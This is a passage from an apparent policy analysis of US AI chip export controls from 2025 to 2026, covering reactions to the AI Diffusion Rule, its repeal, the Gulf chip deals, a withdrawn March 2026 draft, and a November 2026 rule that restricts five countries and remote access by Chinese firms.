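The blank list is weak evidence about whether the offer was attractive. On May 12, 2025, three days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. Governments had therefore had only four months to negotiate, most of them with a new administration that might not keep the rule. Even an eager government had good reason to wait. Nobody completed the process, but the list can't show how many governments would have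 done so if the caps had started to bind.

The rule's text remained in the regulations after the announcement. The license exception for the 18 partners was still there on August 7, 2026, as the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chip exports to China by amending a paragraph that came from the AI Diffusion Rule. But the bureau did not use the list of assurances when it gave the UAE's government and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips in July 2026.

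## Responses from the middle tier and the repeal of May 2025

In early 2025, several governments outside the top tier asked Washington to promote them and to explain why it had left them out, but they got little they could act on. Latvia came closest to offering new export controls in return for better access. Industry and outside experts, rather than the governments themselves, predicted a turn to Chinese suppliers. BIS dropped the rule in May, two days before most of its requirements took effect, so it is unknown how these governments would have behaved with the caps in force.

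### Asking for reasons and promotion

Poland's ministers complained that Washington had not consulted them. Digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski called the decision "incomprehensible" and wanted the United States to treat all EU countries alike, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Poland's embassy in Washington asked for the reasons behind the decision. On January 15 a deputy foreign minister met the US ambassador, and the American side promised further talks, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). In the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), three industry groups asked for Poland to be placed in the top tier.

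Poland kept pressing after President Trump took office. Gawkowski raised the limits with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February, according to a wire story that Froggyweb reposted. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, said in the same story that the Biden administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason" for Poland's tier. He saw "a big chance" of promotion based on the new administration's review of the rule, which was due to take comments until May 15, rather than on any condition Poland had met.

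Lithuania's economy minister, Lukas Savickas, asked what his country had done wrong. "If there is something we can fix, it has to be done," he said in LRT's *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025). Lithuanians had several theories. One was that companies in the Baltic states had helped re-export sanctioned goods to Russia, which the government could try to stop. The head of an industry association suspected that the market was too small, and the government could not change that. The deputy speaker of parliament thought the exclusion showed that the previous foreign minister's outspoken hostility to China had gained Lithuania nothing.

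In Portugal the leading theory was almost the opposite. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases* attributed the restrictions to the country's closeness to China, whose government has large holdings in Portuguese energy, banking and insurance companies. Both countries were in the middle tier, although Lithuania had confronted China and Portugal had courted it, so neither government could tell from these placements whether its China policy mattered.

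Portugal's ministries declined to comment, but a source told ECO News that the government had sent counterarguments to the US authorities. When the newspaper asked the US embassy in Lisbon why Portugal was not in the top tier, the embassy replied that it had "nothing to share" and suggested submitting a public comment.

In Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*, Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said he couldn't tell whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development. Better security would have addressed only the first of these motives. By April the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs had hired the law firm Akin Gump to help it win full access to the chips. The contract also covered possible lobbying against Trump's 31% tariff on Swiss goods, according to newspaper reports cited in Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires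 US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. There is no evidence that Switzerland offered a concession on either chips or tariffs to gain ground on the other.

Estonia mainly protested. Prime Minister Kristen Michal called the division of Europe "neither reasonable nor acceptable" and promised to raise it with Washington, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025). AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, quoted his foreign minister calling the decision "completely thoughtless and harmful".

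The evidence on India and Israel concerns their companies' options, so it doesn't show whether either government sought to move to a less restrictive tier or offered anything in return. Hughes Hubbard's *Navigating New US AI Controls* advised companies in middle-tier countries, including these two, on how to get national VEU status. Companies without that status would have to compete with other importers for the national quota before it ran out.

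### Status mattered before the caps did

Most of the European governments had little immediate need for more chips than the rule allowed. Standerski estimated that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). Portugal's Deucalion supercomputer had about 130 graphics processors, while the national cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

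Switzerland was more exposed to the cap. Its Alps supercomputer used 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, about a fifth of the cap if each counts as one H100. Those chips would not have counted toward the cap, but their replacements would have. The Swiss science-policy group CH++ calculated that the cap would allow only about 16,500 of the latest chips, and that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60% of them.

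The rule's first harm to Portugal was to its reputation. Rui Oliveira, who directs a Portuguese computing center, told ECO News that a map showing Portugal restricted and its neighbors unrestricted would make people ask "why Portugal?". The rule offered to double the cap in return for government assurances, but a higher cap would not have fixed this, since Portugal would still have been in the middle tier. The offer therefore had little appeal for a government that was nowhere near its limit and mainly wanted Washington to treat it as an ally.

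### Offers of new export controls

Latvia linked new controls to the American rule more directly than the others. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported that EU members had added AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their control lists. It mentioned the planned American limits on Nvidia chips and said that EU countries had worked to strengthen their own controls and "promote trust between transatlantic partners".

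The ministry gave other reasons, including the danger that Russia would use the technology in its war against Ukraine. The United States and its partners had been encouraging such controls since 2022. Latvia's cabinet considered the ministry's report on May 20, a week after BIS announced the repeal. The American limits may have given EU governments another reason to adopt controls they already wanted, but Latvia was not moved to a less restrictive tier in return.

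The Swiss Federal Council ordered new export controls on December 13, 2024, a month before BIS published the rule, so they were not a response to it. The Council ordered them because disagreements among governments had blocked updates to the multilateral lists. On April 2, it announced in *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) that Switzerland would control new technologies in line with its main trading partners.

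Changes of this kind could have helped Switzerland qualify for easier access to particular goods under License Exception Implemented Export Controls, but the AI Diffusion Rule had no comparable test for qualifying. Olga Baranova of CH++ still thought Switzerland should prove its reliability and offer "additional guarantees", according to Swissinfo's *US restricts Switzerland’s access to AI chips*. The Swiss government, however, did not know which guarantees the US government wanted.

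Portugal also had two measures in its favor, according to ECO News. In 2023 its authorities had in practice banned the Chinese company Huawei from supplying 5G networks, and in 2024 the government had started putting a new EU cybersecurity directive into national law, though that work stalled when the government fell. Neither measure was a response to the rule, and BIS had not published anything to show whether they would count.

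### The European single market

The European Commission objected on the day the White House announced the rule. In a *Joint Statement*, executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They wanted the EU to be able to buy advanced chips without limits, and complained about the restrictions on some member states and their companies.

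In a joint statement published by the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the three Baltic governments warned that the split would create "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market", which lets goods, services and businesses move freely among EU countries. The Commissioners did not spell out this effect. The Baltic governments offered to work with the Commission and Washington. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, made the same argument about the single market to BIS and complained of unfair discrimination among EU members.

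The rule would have made access to chips within the EU depend on where a company had its data center and its headquarters, although EU law lets German and Polish companies operate in both countries. A German company could have bought chips freely for a data center in Germany, but beyond small purchases it would have needed American permission to move them to a data center in Poland. A Polish company would have faced limits even on a data center in Germany, because its headquarters were in the middle tier.

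The limits also complicated the Commission's plan to subsidize at least five "AI gigafactories", data centers with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. Each gigafactory would have needed at least twice the national cap of a middle-tier member, although a validated company could have exceeded that cap. A Commission official called access to chips a "relevant practical consideration" but still encouraged Portugal to apply, according to ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025).

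The same article reported a possible early effect on investment. The Spanish property company Merlin cut the planned capacity of a data center near Lisbon to a third. Its chief executive told shareholders that it had removed 72 megawatts from Portugal and added 78 in Madrid. ECO News linked this to the chip limits, but the remarks it quoted don't include a reason. If the limits were the cause, they affected investment before any company had to comply with them.

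DIGITALEUROPE asked BIS to put the whole EU in the top tier. This would have ended the division between member states, but it would also have required BIS to trust the least effective enforcement in the EU, since national authorities license exports and investigate violations. It might also have weakened each member state's incentive to enforce the controls. If Lithuania's tier had depended on the EU as a whole, its government would have had less to gain by stopping re-exports to Russia, and Germany could have lost access because of failures in other member states.

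### What the public comments asked for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 public comments by mid-May. Trade associations asked in their comments for a different list of trusted countries.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, wanted BIS to use the EAR's existing country groups. It argued that these groups reflected careful judgments about security, and that a new list would mean extra work for companies and officials. It also said it was inexplicable that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle tier, although the correct number was 19. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic made nearly the same case in its *Contribution of the Czech Confederation of Industry to the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), and added that BIS had given NATO members favorable treatment in earlier chip rules.

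Their proposal would have helped almost everyone who had complained. Poland, the Czech Republic, the Baltic states, Portugal, Switzerland and India were all in A:5, and the chip association also described A:6, which included Israel, as a low-risk group. But A:5 had no published conditions for joining either.

In their comments on the tiers, the two associations and DIGITALEUROPE asked BIS to redraw the list and did not propose criteria for moving between tiers. This makes sense because a better list would have helped their members at once, whereas with criteria their members would have had to wait while governments tried to qualify.

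The chip association also objected to the caps. It expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to keep competitors from getting any. A separate BIS rule would have made the problem worse. Unfinished chips often pass through several factories in different countries, so BIS could have counted the same computing power against a cap more than once. The association added that some members' products had become almost four times as powerful in two years, so the limit on small purchases was already out of date.

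Other responses focused more on what importing countries should do. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from a Washington think tank, recommended strict import limits for countries that did not uphold American export controls, including allies. Anthropic, the American AI developer, proposed a way for countries to change tier. CEPA's *Trump should support European AI allies*, from another think tank, made a smaller request. It said Washington should publicly state any security concerns it had about Poland and the Baltic states, which would have answered Savickas's question.

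### The companies and the rule's defenders

Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*, and Oracle, which runs data centers around the world, also opposed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had written complicated limits without formally consulting companies, and that foreign customers would come to see American suppliers as unreliable.

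Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defended the rule, arguing that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so had a commercial interest in limiting their access to chips. It also wanted the coming AI data centers to be built "in America and by American firms".

### Predictions about other suppliers

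Critics in Europe and the United States predicted that restricted countries would look for other suppliers and partners. Polish industry experts warned that these countries might turn to Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025), and the Czech confederation warned that allies might seek other partners in AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected some customers to accept inferior technology if it was easier to get.

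This was hard to do in the short term. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, judged Huawei at least one to two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing, though he thought Poland and the Baltic states would feel bitterly slighted. By Anthropic's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. A government that left the American system in 2025 would have been at a serious disadvantage, but the threat to leave could have become more credible as Chinese chips improved and the fixed caps fell further behind.

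Poland announced a plan to attract chip investors and increase its "technological sovereignty" in February, on the same day that Standerski discussed the limits in parliament, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). But in 2024 it had already promised Intel 1.7 billion euros for a plant, so its interest in domestic chipmaking was not new. The plan is weak evidence that the rule pushed Poland toward other suppliers, and it did not involve buying from China.

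### The May 2025 decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the repeal on May 13, 2025, one day later than the date in Digital Policy Alert's record. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the repeal and, later, a replacement rule. The immediate change was that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce the rule.

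BIS argued that the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Polish and Baltic governments had been making a similar objection to second-tier status since January. The Portugal News (2025) reported that the rule was particularly important for Portugal because it had put the country in a lower category than Spain, France and Italy.

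It is difficult to tell how much the foreign complaints mattered, because the new administration might well have dropped the rule even if Poland had never complained. Kessler had already expressed reservations at his Senate confirmation hearing in February, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Republican senators had criticized the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Kessler also rejected the Biden administration's AI policies in general as "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

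BIS could have answered the diplomatic objection by moving more allies to the top tier, publishing a way for countries to leave the middle tier, or no longer ranking countries. Kessler promised to share American technology with "trusted foreign countries" but did not explain how a country could become one. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's chips, the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and ways to prevent diversion. BIS was still worried about where chips went, but for the moment it was asking companies rather than foreign governments to do more about it.

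The repeal gave every middle-tier country the same relief on the same day, even if its government had done nothing to seek it. Poland had lobbied for months, and Switzerland had hired a law firm.

The EU made a firmer commitment in August 2025, after the threat of caps had gone. In a joint trade statement with the United States, it agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt US security standards to "avoid technology leakage to destinations of concern", according to the South China Morning Post. The EU made this commitment for all its members, as part of a wider deal that included tariffs.

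## Separate deals and the withdrawn draft of March 2026

After the repeal, the US government decided who could buy advanced chips mostly country by country and company by company. The UAE and Saudi Arabia received large approvals after agreeing to invest in the United States, and the UAE later moved to a more favorable country group. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a worldwide rule based on the Gulf deals, but withdrew it after about two weeks.

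The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was also still in the EAR in July 2026. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS explained that it was enforcing the requirement only for the countries and companies it had restricted before the Diffusion Rule. Exporters could sell freely to Poland because BIS had chosen not to enforce the requirement there. BIS could reverse that choice with new guidance, without moving Poland to another country group.

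### Approvals for G42 and Humain

The United States and the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework in May 2025, the same month that BIS announced the repeal. On November 19 the Commerce Department authorized chip exports to the Emirati company G42 and to Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At about 60,000 TPP per GB300, that comes to:

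35,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 133,000 H100 equivalents

Each approval allowed more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for the whole UAE, but only about a third more than the rule would have let a single national VEU own by the end of 2025.

Humain had announced projects that would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, so the approval covered about 6% of its plans. Commerce didn't necessarily refuse the rest, since companies often announce more than they are ready to buy.

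The UAE waited six months after signing the framework to get the approval. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) attributed the approval to "sustained engagement between both governments" and listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and chipmaking. The Biden administration had also been slow and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

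### Investment, security and China

US licenses for the American chipmakers Nvidia and Cerebras required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest in the United States, as Reuters reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

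The security conditions were much vaguer, at least in public. Commerce required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them in its statement, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies when Commerce announced the approvals. The conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule had at least been public. In late 2025, a government that wanted the same deal as the UAE could work out roughly what to invest, but not what security to offer.

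It is also unclear what the Gulf governments promised about China. The Carnegie Endowment had urged Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries in return for American chips, which would go further than G42's earlier divestment. Commerce did not mention China in its November statement, nor did BIS in its July 2026 press release on the UAE. The agreements may well contain unpublished terms. The public limits are BIS's general restrictions on Chinese-owned companies and on particular users and uses, which the July rule left in force.

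Publishing the terms could have helped Washington attract other buyers. Soliman (2026) argued in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that codifying the Gulf security standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American over Chinese technology.

### The UAE's promotion in July 2026

BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 on July 10, 2026, citing the country's defense partnership and trade with the United States. It also said that the UAE had played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*), and that Emirati investment in the United States was worth over $1 trillion. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and noted that the bureau had an export control officer there.

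The last of these reasons is about preventing diversion, but BIS named no law or enforcement action that had made the UAE's controls good enough. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI* treated the promotion as a reward for military help. The timing fits that explanation, since the promotion came five months after the strikes began and 14 months after the framework. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also cited the UAE's reaffirmed promise to match its spending with investment in American AI infrastructure.

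For chips, the promotion mattered less than the list of approved entities that came with it. Moving to A:5 would normally have freed the UAE from the chip license requirement, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted only:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies;
- eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

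The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise. If the two firms have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to keep their status. Becoming U.S. companies may be their surest way to keep license-free access, but BIS did not define what that would involve.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company within another five days. The UAE rule sets a deadline but specifies very little about what an applicant must show, the reverse of what the AI Diffusion Rule offered national VEUs. For the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, BIS would consider American security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply and its record,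 but it gave no separate test for chips.

BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, without saying why. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The connection doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule, but BIS had no published test to show that MGX deserved this treatment and other companies did not.

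### The Gulf in late 2026

G42 was planning a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. In late October 2026, about 17 months after the two governments signed their framework, G42 expected only the first 200 megawatts to begin operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That is 4% of the planned campus. Licensing probably caused only part of the delay, because a campus of this size also needs buildings and a lot of electricity.

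Saudi Arabia was not part of the July rule, so its buyers still needed licenses. Even so, Humain was serving customers with AMD chips in the kingdom by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

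The UAE got a better country group and a list of companies that could skip licensing, while Saudi Arabia got approvals for particular purchases. Those approvals may be enough for now for a government that mainly wants data centers, but each further order depends on another American decision.

### The March 2026 draft

On March 5, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had taken in the Gulf. Their draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions depended mainly on the size of the purchase, as Tom's Hardware and TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) described:

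| GB300 chips | H100 equivalents | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Up to 3,800 | A fairly simple review, with some exemptions |
| Above 1,000 | Above 3,800 | Permission before applying for a license; disclosure of business activities; possible inspections |
| Up to 100,000 | Up to 379,000 | The conditions above, and possibly assurances from the buyer's government |
| 200,000 or more, for one company in one country | 758,000 or more | Participation by the host government; security commitments; matching investment in American AI infrastructure |

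A small order would have qualified for an exemption only if the chipmaker monitored the chips after export and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a large cluster. The software would have addressed GAO's old objection to the computer tiers, that buyers could link many small machines.

The draft would have taken away the near-unlimited access that Britain, Japan and other close allies had kept under the AI Diffusion Rule. Countries in that rule's middle tier could have been better off under the draft. One company buying 100,000 GB300s would have had more computing power than the rule would have allowed a national VEU in 2027, and the reports mention no national cap. Poland, which had asked in 2025 for the same treatment as Germany, would have got it, mostly because Germany's terms would have become worse.

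Countries still mattered for the largest projects, which the United States would have approved only in allied nations. The draft did not specify an investment ratio, so an allied government would have known that it had to invest but not how much. Few companies would have had projects this large soon. The British company Nscale was planning to supply Microsoft with roughly 200,000 chips, but across four sites in the United States and Europe.

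This would have given countries a route to larger orders rather than to a better tier. A government could have seen roughly what Washington wanted for each order size, and a country that had always been in the middle tier could have sought a large order without first persuading anyone to promote it. But it would have had to meet the conditions again for each large project, and a good record would not necessarily have made the next approval easier.

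### The withdrawal

Commerce sent the draft to the White House office that reviews regulations on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13. The administration gave no substantive reason. A US official told Reuters that the document "was always a draft and remains a draft" and that the discussions had been preliminary. But according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), Commerce had submitted it as a final rule, which suggests that at least some officials thought it was nearly ready.

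A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. This is an outsider's guess, but it is plausible because the administration had repealed the AI Diffusion Rule for burdening companies and offending allies, and a worldwide permit system risked doing both. When news of the draft came out, Commerce insisted it would not return to the Biden rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

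The withdrawal left BIS without the general replacement it had promised in May 2025. Governments outside the Gulf could see that investment had helped the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but they had no published terms for making their own offers.

### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, the International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, launched the American AI Exports Program. Fudan University researchers described the program and the BIS draft as separate, parallel initiatives. That seems right, because ITA can help companies sell chips abroad, but BIS decides whether the sale needs a license.

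American companies lead consortia that each offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration took proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and received 78. On November 16, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the department had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

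Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that selected consortia get help from American diplomats, priority referrals for federal financing and faster export-control reviews. These benefits don't change a country's license status. Countries don't join the program, and a faster review can still end in refusal. Faster reviews might save a buyer in Saudi Arabia months, but they don't help buyers in countries where BIS doesn't enforce the license requirement, because those purchases aren't reviewed.

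The program did give American companies a published procedure, which foreign governments lacked. Commerce judged proposals on compliance with the program's requirements, contribution to its policy goals, national security and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. These criteria are broad, but a company could address each of them in an application. Since November 30, companies have also been able to seek support for a single foreign deal without offering the full package.

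Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A foreign government has no reason to give Washington anything in return for deals that would have happened without the program. To influence governments, Commerce would need to make its support conditional on steps such as improving their export controls.

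### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that aims to secure the supplies needed to build AI, including chips and minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with seven allies. By late June 2026 its members included India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That week 35 countries also signed a declaration under the initiative, committing themselves to policies that favor AI growth over strict regulation, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported.

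The consultancy BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* predicted that members of Pax Silica would benefit from advanced chips and "respite from various export controls". But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, confirmed when he introduced it to foreign journalists that his department still took part in reviewing every license for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

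The members' treatment since then doesn't support the prediction. The UAE moved to a better country group two weeks after the June meeting, but BIS did not mention Pax Silica in its long list of reasons. In November, BIS named Singapore, which was also a member, as one of five countries that would face new chip restrictions. Membership may still help a government make its case in Washington. In August, the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). But the State Department does not write the EAR, so it can't promise members a better tier without BIS.

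### Paying for access or improving controls

The Gulf agreements and the March draft made investment a condition of access. Section 5(k) and License Exception Implemented Export Controls instead rewarded countries for controlling sensitive goods. These two conditions favor different countries and address different problems.

Requiring investment favors rich countries. Tom's Hardware calculated that a dollar-for-dollar requirement would double the price of chips for foreign buyers, which overstates the cost because the investor would own something in the United States and might profit from it. But if a company wanted to spend $10 billion on data centers at home, someone would still have to find another $10 billion for American ones. The UAE could do that easily. Latvia probably could not, and the controls on AI and chip technology that it adopted in 2025 would not have counted toward the investment.

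Matching investment also does little to stop diversion. Building a data center in Texas does not make the owner's poorly guarded data center in another country any more secure. Investment might deter diversion indirectly, because a government with large assets in the United States has more to lose if it lets chips reach China. But the United States could also lose jobs and data centers by punishing a major investor, so investment could make Washington less willing to enforce the rules.

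Investment makes more sense if the aim is to keep AI development in the United States, since better enforcement by a foreign customs service would not help with that. If a foreign buyer invests a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spends at home, half of the combined spending goes to the United States. This is close to the AI Diffusion Rule's requirement that trusted American companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

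Officials can also measure investment more easily than the quality of a country's export controls, although they still have to decide which investments count. The UAE already had over $1 trillion invested in the United States, so it might have made some of the matching investments anyway. BIS reported in July that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment, but did not report how much it had spent.

A country can improve its controls without being rich, though it needs competent officials and has to accept some lost trade. The improvements also last longer than a single deal, because the same customs officers and laws can stop other sensitive goods. The main drawback for Washington is having to judge whether the controls work in practice, which takes time and staff. Washington also gives up the chance to ask for something else. The Carnegie Endowment warned that if the United States asked for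 too many other things, such as purchases of American soybeans, it could end up trading a major strategic technology for minor concessions.

The UAE offered investment, military support and better controls, so we can't tell from its promotion which of these BIS would have accepted alone. The March draft might have answered this for the largest projects, but press reports of it differ. Bloomberg reported that governments would have had to offer both strict security commitments and matching investment, while Reuters reported a requirement for investment or security guarantees. If Reuters was right, a rich government could have obtained chips by investing, without making them more secure.

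## The November 2026 rule and its five named countries

In November 2026, eight months after the Commerce Department withdrew its worldwide draft, the United States again put friendly countries in a restrictive tier for chips. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but BIS has not announced a way for a country to leave it. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore had all acted against suspected chip smuggling before BIS listed them.

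### The license requirement

BIS released the rule on November 16 as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and take comments later. It took effect on November 19. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to skip the usual notice and comment. Governments and companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but the license requirement applies in the meantime.

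The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the risk of diversion as its only reason for choosing the five countries. It called this risk "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the explanation that follows. These standards differ because a government could try to lower its risk to normal if BIS explained how it measured risk, but only BIS can decide what risk it will accept.

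The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule put all five countries in its middle tier, where each buyer would have been able to import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS's outline of the November rule mentions neither this allowance nor a national cap. Small buyers are therefore probably worse off than under the AI Diffusion Rule, while large buyers could be better off if BIS grants licenses freely.

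BIS exempted shipments to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, as long as exporters report the shipments. Google can therefore import chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. So would a Japanese or German competitor, even though it could import the same chips freely at home.

This exemption makes some sense as a precaution, since American prosecutors can reach an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over everyone else in five growing markets. The AI Diffusion Rule would have offered a similar advantage to companies from its 18 partner countries, but only if they met detailed security conditions. BIS's summary mentions no conditions for the new exemption other than the reports.

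The listing also affects companies that design chips. Under an earlier BIS rule, chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip, unless the designer has approved status or can overcome the presumption in another way. The November rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome it if they are in countries that face a license requirement for advanced chips. A designer in Singapore could therefore have more trouble getting its chips made in Taiwan, even if it buys nothing from Nvidia.

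### Chinese customers in foreign data centers

The rule's other main control applies to data centers in every foreign country, including close allies. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

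Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. That threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or only about 200 GB300s. It is very low compared with what a developer needs to train a frontier model. If a Chinese company rented 758 H100s and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used as its threshold for model weights:

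758 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 333 million seconds, or about 10.6 years

BIS wanted to limit the computing power available for running advanced models as well as for frontier training. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. Operators must add up the computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This addresses the weakness that GAO found in the limits on single computers in 2000. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts from several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

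The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has received its chips. An operator that was already doing so above the threshold must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security.

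This control also applies to American companies in the five named countries. Google can bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one if it knows it will rent more than 12 million TPP of those chips to Chinese customers.

### The tiers at the end of 2026

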